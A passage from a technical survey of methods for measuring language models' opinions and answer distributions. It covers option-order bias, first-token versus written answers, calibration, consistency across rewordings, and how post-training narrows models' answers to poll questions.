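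Another approach is to let the model write freely and have a judge model sort the replies. This picks up refusals and hedged answers that a single letter can't express, but the result depends on the judge. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues tried Mistral-7B as a judge of replies to OpinionQA questions. Its labels matched the human labels for only 35% of replies when the prompt had no examples and 72% when it had four. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled replies, its labels matched for 99%.

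Finally, one can ask the model to state a percentage for each answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to write out the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. So a model's stated percentages can be quite different from how often it gives each answer. On opinion polls, stated percentages are also usually estimates of what the public thinks rather than of how the model's own answers are distributed.

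*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variations on these methods by having ten open models predict people's answers to political questions. The options appeared with and without letters, each in the original order and in reverse. The table shows how well each method's answers agreed across these four presentations, using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

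| Method | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Choice restricted to valid options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Stated percentages | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then sorted | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In the second row, the software blocks every output except a valid option. Larger models gave much steadier answers under every method except first-token probabilities, and Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities for simulated surveys. Their advice concerns predicting what particular people would say. First-token probabilities are still useful for measuring the spread of a model's own answers because they can detect small changes that sampling would miss, provided the researcher accounts for option order and format.

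### The census questions and the letter A

Much of the concern about option order goes back to *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). The paper tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions ask about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and the models' answers could be compared with those of about 3.2 million people. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The newest, in the version published in 2024, were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

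They began with pretrained models and the census's option order. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Yet each model's answers to the two questions had similar entropy. Entropy depended much more on model size than on the question, which suggested that the models were responding to something other than the questions' content.

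To find out, they repeated each question with the options in different orders, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For most questions they used every possible order. They then computed the A-bias, the average probability of choosing the letter A minus the probability for an unbiased model with $k$ options:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{“A”}) - \frac{1}{k}.$$

A model that chooses A 90% of the time on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.40. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as pretrained ones.

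To adjust for the bias, they averaged the probability of each answer, rather than each letter, over the different orders. For example, a hypothetical model might give A a probability of 90% whatever the options say. It would answer "male" 90% of the time when "male" is listed first and 10% of the time when "female" is first, for an average of 50%. The entropy is 0.47 bits under each order, but the averaged distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

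As with averaging over wordings, the average alone can't distinguish this model from one that really gives each answer 50% under both orders. A standard identity separates the two cases:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{o=1}^{m} H(p_o) + I,$$

where $p_o$ is the answer distribution under order $o$, $\bar p$ is the average over $m$ orders, and $I$ is the entropy that comes from changing the order. The letter-driven model's 1 bit consists of 0.47 bits within each order and 0.53 bits from changing it. The evenly split model's consists of 1 bit and 0. If fine-tuning raises a model's adjusted entropy, therefore, the cause may just be a stronger preference for the letter A.

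After the adjustment, pretrained models of every size gave close to uniform answers on practically every question. The entropy of the instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, so the content of the questions seems to have had more influence. Their answers were still generally more uniform than the census population's. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were closer to uniform than to the census.

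This also undermines some claims about whose opinions models share. Santurkar and colleagues found that pretrained models most resembled lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, within the income, ideology and religion categories, these groups' answers in those polls were the closest to uniform, so a model answering almost at random would resemble them too.

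### Option order in newer models

Newer models are less sensitive to option order, though the problem hasn't gone away. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question in MMLU, the test of factual knowledge, at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the accuracies. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy differed by 15.3 percentage points between the best and worst positions, and by 56.9 points when the prompt included five sample answers. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 3.6 and 2.2 points. Size doesn't guarantee a small gap. DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had a gap of 8.1 points without sample answers, though asking it to think step by step reduced the gap to 1.5 points.

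Those questions have correct answers, and a model's knowledge of the answer can outweigh the effect of position. Opinion questions have no correct answer to counter a bias towards a particular letter, so the effect may well be larger. Grief-Albert and colleagues encountered this problem when testing pretrained Qwen3 models on polls. The 8B model's first-token probabilities matched people's answers best, while the 14B model did about as badly as a uniform guess and showed signs of position bias. They switched to free-text answers for their main experiment.

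Researchers no longer typically find that assistant models spread their answers too evenly. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) covers models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On six questions with five options each, answers from a model that was not told whom to play had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. About 60% of the answers were the midpoint and the rest were at the two ends of the scale, so the variance looked normal even though the model never used two of the five options. These figures come from counts of sampled replies, whereas the census experiment averaged probabilities over option orders, which by itself makes answers look more even. This difference in method probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

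Shuffling doesn't help with yes-or-no questions if the model favours one of the two words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme preferences like this even in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models. A researcher can detect them by also asking about the opposite statement.

### First tokens and written answers

An assistant model might begin its reply with "Sure!" or "As an AI" instead of an answer letter. A researcher can still compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the start of the reply, but the comparison describes replies that the model was unlikely to give.

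Wang and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each with ten different option orders. They compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the choice in the written reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explained a large part of the mismatch, but a considerable share had nothing to do with them. The 7B model refused to answer about half the questions in its written replies, while the first-token method still produced a letter for many of them.

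Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch for most models, but a sample answer in the prompt could make it worse. When the sample answer was "C", the 70B model's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction.

Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered. For the 7B model under the loosest instruction, the entropy of its choices across the ten orders was 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for written answers. Some of this difference probably comes from refusals, since a model that refuses under all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent even though it never chose an option.

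*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up on MMLU by Wang, Hu and colleagues, makes refusals a less likely explanation. Gemma-7B's first token and written answer disagreed 56.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text, so the text was the better measure of the model's knowledge. Shuffling the options also changed the written answers less than the first-token answers. For Mistral-7B, which usually began its response with the answer letter, the two methods were equally sensitive to order. The first-token method's poor results therefore come largely from reading a position where the model isn't giving its answer. Reading a later position, since Gemma often started with "Answer:", helped only slightly.

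These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Jian and colleagues' close match shows that a well-designed prompt can largely remove the problem. But fine-tuning can bring it back, because it often changes how replies begin. In the following invented example, a model usually answers in sentences until fine-tuning on short replies teaches it to give only a letter every time. The opinions in its replies stay the same.

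| Model | Replies that are a bare letter | A among bare letters | A among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 10% | 80% | 26% |
| Fine-tuned variant | 100% | 26% | 26% |

Support for A falls from 80% to 26% when measured by the first-token method, but the written replies don't change. A researcher who also recorded the valid mass would see it rise from 10% to 100% and suspect that the drop came from the answer format. Comparisons between pretrained and assistant models have the same weakness, because pretrained models give many more invalid replies. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found this with survey questions.

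One remedy is to start the model's reply for it, for example with "Answer:", and read the next token. This puts the answer at the same position in each reply, but it also makes a model answer when it would otherwise have refused.

Reasoning models need a different method. With its default settings, Qwen3-0.6B starts its reply with a marker that opens a reasoning block. Ansari measured the marker's probability at 99.965%, which left almost none for the answers. Measuring the probabilities right after the reasoning isn't enough either, because the reasoning may already have determined the answer. If half the runs reach "yes" and half reach "no", the final token can be nearly certain in each run even though the model is equally likely to give either answer. Detecting that split requires repeated runs, each with fresh reasoning.

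### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to its most likely option. Calibration is about whether that confidence is deserved. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The usual score, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

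where $B_m$ is a group of answers with similar confidence, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

An opinion question has no correct answer, so acc is undefined. A model that answers 9 on gay marriage with 97% probability is confident, but we can't say whether it is overconfident. Comparing its probabilities with the shares of the public that hold each view would only test how well it predicts public opinion. The evidence on calibration therefore comes from factual questions, and it matters here because it shows which kinds of training leave a model's probabilities meaningful.

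In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied calibration over meanings, treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer even though their tokens differ. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Pretrained models, including the small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence.

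Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Counting only whether the top answer is right, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce this to 0.673. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. It needs this information before it starts writing because it has to adjust the probability of every possible phrasing. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind are left. Their experiments support the claim that pretraining finds these improvements, but it remains partly a conjecture.

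The argument applies to models trained to reproduce text, on questions similar to their training data, when the model can predict its answer in advance. Calibration often failed outside those conditions. On mathematics problems, pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step, presumably because they couldn't predict what answer the reasoning would lead to. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained with both SFT and DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the pretrained model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. Preference optimization rewards the preferred answer and has no term that keeps probabilities in line with accuracy.

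However, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that SFT on a general instruction dataset worsened the calibration of several pretrained models on MMLU. This is compatible with the result from Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, whereas MMLU measures confidence in the letter of an answer choice. Huang and colleagues also treat MMLU as a different kind of data from the instruction dataset, and the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in training. Nakkiran and colleagues' favourable result for SFT also comes from a single family of models.

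Training can change how certain a model is in general, so an experiment on opinions should also include factual questions, such as the one about a spider's legs.

### A protocol for before-and-after comparisons

The following procedure would guard against most of these errors at modest cost.

1. Choose at least 50 opinion questions before training, and add factual questions of the same format. Give them to the starting model and to every fine-tuned variant under identical conditions.
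2. Write about five wordings of each question. Include some that reverse the statement, so that a habit of answering "yes" doesn't look like support.
3. Change the option order. With four options, four prompts are enough to put every option in every position once, as in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), whereas using every order takes 24. Shuffling would make a rating scale confusing, so reverse it instead. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale's length.
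4. Use two methods. Record first-token probabilities together with the valid mass, and collect written replies for a judge model that has been checked against human labels. If only the first-token probabilities change, suspect the reply format.
5. Spend the budget on wordings and orders before repeats. In an analysis that Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review in *GYROval*, going from 1 to 20 repeats of each prompt raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.
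6. Train each variant with at least three seeds, and compare its distance from the starting model with the distances between seeds.
7. Report the shift, the entropy within each prompt and the entropy from changing the prompt as separate numbers. Calculate the error bars from averages per question, because replies to the same question aren't independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, then 50 replies to each of nine questions carry about as much information as 18 independent replies, not 450.

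Measuring first-token probabilities for 50 questions, each with five wordings and four answer orders per wording, takes 1,000 short runs per model. The written replies and the extra training runs will usually take more compute.

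## Consistency across rewordings: the ValueConsistency study

If a model supports a policy under one wording of a question and opposes it under another, neither answer is good evidence of its values, even if the model is confident in both. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested for this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Large models were fairly consistent, about as much as people or more so. Pretrained models were generally more consistent than the assistant models built from them. This difference isn't enough to show that post-training unsettles a model's opinions, because a model with no opinion can also get a perfect score under the study's scoring method.

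### Questions, wordings and models

Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to write most of their dataset, ValueConsistency. They had it list controversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, such as abortion or nuclear power, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving or sushi. It then wrote about four yes-or-no questions per topic and about five wordings of each question. The dataset has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, counting every wording and translation separately, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics without the translations.

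Each answer has a label for whether it supports or opposes the topic. A "yes" to "Do you support the concept of factory farming?", for example, counts as opposition to animal rights. With these labels, Moore and colleagues could compare a model's answers across:

- different wordings of one question
- different questions on one topic
- a multiple-choice answer and a written argument, with Llama 3 judging which side the argument favoured
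- translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese

The researchers checked the English wordings themselves. For the other languages, they asked bilingual annotators whether all the wordings of a question asked the same thing, and 69% of the judgements were "yes". That is better than chance, but some of the inconsistency in those languages may come from wordings that differ in meaning.

The main comparison covers the pretrained and assistant versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi, all with at least 34 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, Moore and colleagues used first-token probabilities and randomised the order of the options. They also asked 165 people the controversial US questions. Of these people, 84 answered several questions on one topic and 81 answered rewordings.

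### The Jensen-Shannon score

Total variation and Wasserstein distance compare two distributions, but five wordings produce five. Moore and colleagues start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution $Q$ predicts answers drawn from another, $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

This becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to an answer that $P$ sometimes gives. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids that by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

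$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

For a longer list, they find the centroid, which is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from those on the list. The inconsistency score is the average distance from the centroid, so 0 means the distribution never changed.

The highest score comes from a complete reversal. Suppose a model supports euthanasia with certainty under one wording, (1, 0), and opposes it with certainty under another, (0, 1). The centroid is (0.5, 0.5), and the midpoint between the centroid and (1, 0) is (0.75, 0.25). The two KL terms are

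$$\ln\frac{1}{0.75} \approx 0.288 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.75} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} \approx 0.144,$$

and their average is 0.216. Moore and colleagues give the ceiling as about 0.46, which is the square root of 0.216. Their formula doesn't include a square root, but they evidently took one, because the same calculation with three possible answers gives 0.318, whose root is the 0.56 they report for that case.

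### Pretrained models, assistant models and people

On US topics in English, the scores across different questions on the same topic were as follows.

| | Mean inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, assistant | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The assistant version's consistency depended heavily on the topic, as people's did. It scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the pretrained version scored about 0.1 and 0.2.

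The questions may explain part of that contrast. All four on women's rights point the same way, and few people would object to equal pay for equal work. The five on euthanasia ask whether it is morally acceptable and should be legal, but also whether people could misuse it. Someone who wants legal euthanasia with strict safeguards could reasonably answer "yes" to all five. If "yes" counts as opposition on the two questions about risks, that person would score around 0.45, almost the maximum.

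A model with a habit of saying "yes" would produce the same result without having any view on euthanasia. Moore and colleagues found such a habit, but overall consistency hardly changed when they kept only the questions on which "yes" means support. The habit therefore probably doesn't explain the averages, though it could still affect results on single topics.

The results for rewordings of one question are less clear. Moore and colleagues write that the assistant version of Llama 3 was about 33% less consistent than the pretrained version, but in a figure caption they call Llama 3 the exception to the rule that pretrained models are more consistent. In the text, they also contrast Llama 3 with "all other chat models", which were less consistent than their pretrained versions. That contrast makes sense only if the assistant version of Llama 3 was more consistent, so "less consistent" may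 be a slip for "less inconsistent". The appendix doesn't resolve the conflict, so it's safer not to rely on this result.

The comparison with people favours the models. People answered only "yes" or "no", which the score treats as 100% or 0%, so every changed answer counted as a complete reversal. A model can move from 60% to 40% and is penalised much less. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, and the gap between people and models narrowed when they scored only the chosen answers rather than the percentages.

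### Flat answers and steady answers

The same problem affects the comparison between pretrained and assistant models. The table shows invented cases in which a model gives one probability of support on half the questions about a topic and another on the rest.

| Probability of support | Does the preferred answer change? | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | No | 0 |
| Always 50% | It has none | 0 |
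| 60% and 40% | Yes | 0.07 |
| 67% and 33% | Yes | 0.12 |
| 77% and 23% | Yes | 0.20 |
| 90% and 10% | Yes | 0.32 |
| 100% and 0% | Yes | 0.46 |

A model that always answers 50/50 scores as well as one that strongly favors the same answer in every rewording. Pretrained Llama 3's scores ran from 0.07 to 0.20, and a model without strong preferences could get the same scores while reversing its preferred answer on half the questions in every topic.

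An assistant model with the same reversals but more concentrated probabilities would score worse. Preference optimization tends to concentrate probabilities, and people's yes-or-no answers are as concentrated as possible. The ranking of pretrained model, assistant model and people could therefore mostly reflect how concentrated their answers are rather than how settled their views are. This is more plausible because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that pretrained models gave almost equal probability to each possible answer to census questions.

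The appendix doesn't report entropies for individual questions, which would settle the matter. It does report an entropy for the list of answers a model chose, but this shows how often the top answer changed, not how confident the model was each time. The appendix also shows that the option letters received most of the first-token probability, which rules out a low valid mass as the explanation but not an even split between the letters. In a footnote, Moore and colleagues correctly point out that using probabilities lets them distinguish a model that is evenly split every time from one that switches between confident but opposite answers. However, this use of them doesn't distinguish the evenly split model from one that always gives the same confident answer.

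A strong preference for one letter is a less likely explanation. The options were in random order, so a model that always assigned 90% probability to "A" would score about 0.32 on topics where both orders came up equally often, but pretrained Llama 3 never scored above 0.20.

If fine-tuning flattened a model's answers, as it did in Terry's sports experiment, this score could fall, and the model would seem more consistent.

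Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, used a measure that avoids the problem. They gave eight assistant models the Political Compass Test, in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements and receive an economic and a social score from −10 to 10. For each statement, they checked whether the model's most likely answer leaned left on economics or libertarian on social questions. A model that ignores the content gets 50% on this measure. Gemma 3 1B got 50% on both axes, so its position near the centre of the compass wasn't a sign of moderate views. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80% of the statements. Gemma 3 27B got about 70% on both axes. Nobody appears to have run this check on the pretrained models from the 2024 study, though it would be easy to do.

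### Rewording in newer experiments

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, and newer ones mostly give the same answer when only the wording changes. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, with five rewordings of each. The three most consistent models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the majority answer about 90% of the time.

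High agreement isn't always impressive, though. In an invented example, a model says "yes" to 90% of all questions. Two unrelated sets of its answers would then agree 82% of the time by chance. If its answers to the original and reworded questions agree 88% of the time, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33.$$

On this measure, Alhetelah and Ahmad found 0.67 for Claude but only 0.31 for both Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of their rewordings change the meaning. One version of a question asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who prefers generous grants to free tuition could answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

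Models' answers to opinion questions are somewhat less robust to rewording than their answers to factual ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer. When they paraphrased the instructions, the share was 0.94 for factual questions and 0.89 for opinion questions. When they swapped in a few synonyms, the two shares were almost equal. Reordering the options reduced the shares much further, to 0.49 and 0.33. These last two figures need some caution, because it isn't clear that Kamal and colleagues matched the shuffled letters back to their original options. If they compared only the letters, a model that always chose the right answer would look inconsistent.

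Both experiments used temperature 0, which can make a small change in support look large. A move from 51% to 49% counts as a complete reversal, though it barely affects the Jensen-Shannon score. Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature of their four largest models reduced the variation in political scores within each prompt but increased it between prompts, leaving the total roughly the same.

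A few changed answers can move an overall political score a long way. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models gave matching answers to the original and reworded Political Compass 92 to 94% of the time. Yet in English, the economic scores of four models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the test's scoring helps explain this. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, and switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of them moves it by an average of 1.11 points.

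Models are less consistent when more than the wording changes. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) both reworded a request to rate tweets and reversed the five-point scale, and the ratings moved by about one point on average. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models kept the same stance in 118 of 216 cases when the prompt changes included opposing arguments and other languages.

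Consistency also depends on the format of the answer. Moore and colleagues found models only somewhat less consistent in written arguments than in multiple choice, but *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values in models' short and long answers. A model that passes a multiple-choice rewording test may therefore express different values in an essay.

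People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a survey in which people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1% of the answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. This is a useful benchmark for models, although the respondents saw identical wording both times.

### Reasoning before answering

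There isn't much evidence that models give steadier opinions when they reason first. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models about 20 topics, repeating each question five times. The models either answered directly, reasoned first, or reasoned and then reconsidered. Reasoning made repeated answers slightly less alike in nine of the ten models. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.99 when it answered directly, 0.96 when it reasoned first, and 0.93 when it also reconsidered. Kour and colleagues suggest that different lines of reasoning lead to different answers.

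They also measured consistency within a topic, as 1 minus the standard deviation of answers on a scale from −1 to 1. Reasoning changed consistency little in most models. The largest gains were in Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.36 to 0.45, and Granite 3.2 8B, from 0.42 to 0.51. But a model that always answers "neutral" gets a perfect 1 on this measure, much like the 50/50 model above. Llama and Granite gave milder answers when they reasoned, which could account for their gains. GPT-4o's answers became more extreme, and its consistency fell.

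Those experiments relied on prompts to make models reason. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, instead tested five newer models on 100 moral scenarios with their built-in reasoning switched on and off (or, for Gemini 3 Flash, set to low and minimal). The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of those changes may be noise, since verdicts also varied between repeats of the same prompt in up to 7 scenarios per model and setting.

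Reasoning didn't make the verdicts more consistent across rewordings. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave the same verdict on both versions of a scenario in all ten reworded pairs without reasoning and in nine with it, and the other three models' results didn't change. A difference of one pair is far too small to show that reasoning makes verdicts less consistent. Reasoning may have helped models ignore personal details such as nationality or age. When Madur varied these details, DeepSeek's verdicts differed in three of ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with it.

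In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), reasoning generally made the choices of four small models more predictable, but it also increased their bias towards options in a particular position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, where 0 means no bias. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias reversed direction and became stronger.

Consistent reasoning does not show that a model is responding to the question either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated models' explanations across six moral dilemmas by stage of moral reasoning. The average stage differed by only 0.33 between the highest- and lowest-scoring dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning usually varies with the problem. The models were apparently so consistent because they gave much the same kind of argument for every dilemma.

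## Pretrained and assistant models on opinion polls: when post-training narrows answers

Terry's fine-tuning spread out an assistant's political answers, but the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant usually narrows them. A pretrained model tends to spread its answers to a poll question across the options, while the assistant built from it often puts nearly all the probability on one. Researchers have found this with several model families, on American and international surveys. The cause is less clear, and some of the narrowing may have little to do with opinions.

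### The first measurements

Santurkar and colleagues compared OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with and without tuning on human feedback. One tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approving of Joe Biden. People's answers vary much more than that, even within one political party.

To find out whose views the model had narrowed to, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's real answers, as if nearly everyone in the group held its most popular view. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. A test that checks only whether a model picks the Democrats' most common answer would therefore rate it as highly representative of Democrats, even though it leaves out those who gave less common answers.

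In *Position* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues measured the narrowing in more model families, using the models' first-token probabilities on 741 questions from cross-national surveys. The table shows the average entropy of the answers, apparently in nats, and their distance from the US public's answers, measured as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the last column, the researchers randomly reassigned the pretrained model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the entropy the same but removes any link to the options' content.

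| Pretrained model and assistant | Entropy, pretrained | Entropy, assistant | Distance, pretrained | Distance, assistant | Distance, pretrained and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 1.38 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.19 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
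| GPT-3 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The US public's answers had an entropy of 0.99, and the Japanese and German publics' answers had an entropy of 0.96. The pretrained models' answers were therefore too spread out, and those of every assistant except Alpaca were too concentrated. Post-training moved entropy in the right direction but overshot.

The pretrained models were always closer to the public than the assistants were, but the last column makes this less impressive. In four of the six rows, even the shuffled pretrained model is closer to the public than the real assistant is. A model can therefore do better than an assistant on this measure just by spreading its probability across the options, even if its answers have nothing to do with the question. Shuffling made the pretrained models worse, so their answers contained some information about what people think. It made the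 assistants worse by about as much or more (Llama 2 7B's assistant went from 0.56 to 0.66), so they hadn't lost that information, and their answers mostly had too little spread.

The method may also exaggerate the gap in entropy. Sorensen and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over five prompts, each with randomly chosen sample answers. If a model tends to copy the samples, averaging over the prompts inflates its entropy, just as averaging over wordings does. Pretrained models may well be more prone to copying than assistant models.

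On a 120-item personality questionnaire, entropy fell in every model family except GPT-3, where it rose from 0.82 to 0.90. That exception is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the assistant, GPT-3.5 Turbo, or whether the pretrained model in the comparison was its starting point.

### Answering as one person or predicting the public

By 2026, researchers trying to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents had conflicting results. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from treating two tasks as one. In *emulation*, the model answers as a single respondent, and the researcher repeats this many times and counts the answers. In *estimation*, the model states what percentage of the public would choose each option. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it could correctly estimate that 30% of people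 oppose a policy, yet never oppose the policy when answering as a respondent.

The tests used three pairs of models, each with a pretrained and an assistant version: Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. The models answered 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. They answered for the public as a whole and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

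For emulation, the pretrained models continued an interview transcript. To get a Democrat's answer, the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the participant says "I am a Democrat." They instructed the assistants to answer as a person with that attribute. Neither kind of model saw the answer options. Each wrote 100 free-text replies per question, and a judge model matched them to the options. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200 replies, so the results are fairly noisy. About 80 to 90% of the pretrained models' replies were usable by the judge.

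For estimation, the prompt listed the options and both kinds of model filled in the percentages. The table shows the average error over the seven conditions; lower values are closer to the survey.

| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, pretrained | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
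| Olmo 3 7B, pretrained | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretrained | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The pretrained models were better at emulation than the assistants in every pair and every condition. On total variation, all three assistants did worse than a baseline that assigns 25% to each option.

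The pretrained models' advantage over a baseline that gives every answer equal probability is less convincing. They beat that baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 on total variation. They seem to put probability near the right part of the scale without getting the share for each answer right.

The assistants were usually better at estimation than the pretrained models. Olmo 3 7B was an exception for some groups. Its assistant version estimated the views of Americans as a whole more accurately, with a Wasserstein error of 0.351 against 0.529 for the pretrained version. For very conservative people, the assistant's error was 0.760 and the pretrained version's was 0.582.

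Post-training doesn't seem to erase what a model knows about public opinion. The 32B Olmo assistant stated the public's percentages better than any other open model in the experiment, yet its own answers didn't reproduce them. GPT-4o did something similar when Jang and colleagues asked it to answer A 70% of the time. The larger assistants are the better choice for a researcher who only wants percentages, while the pretrained models are better for one who needs the text of many different respondents.

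### Repetition and exaggerated groups

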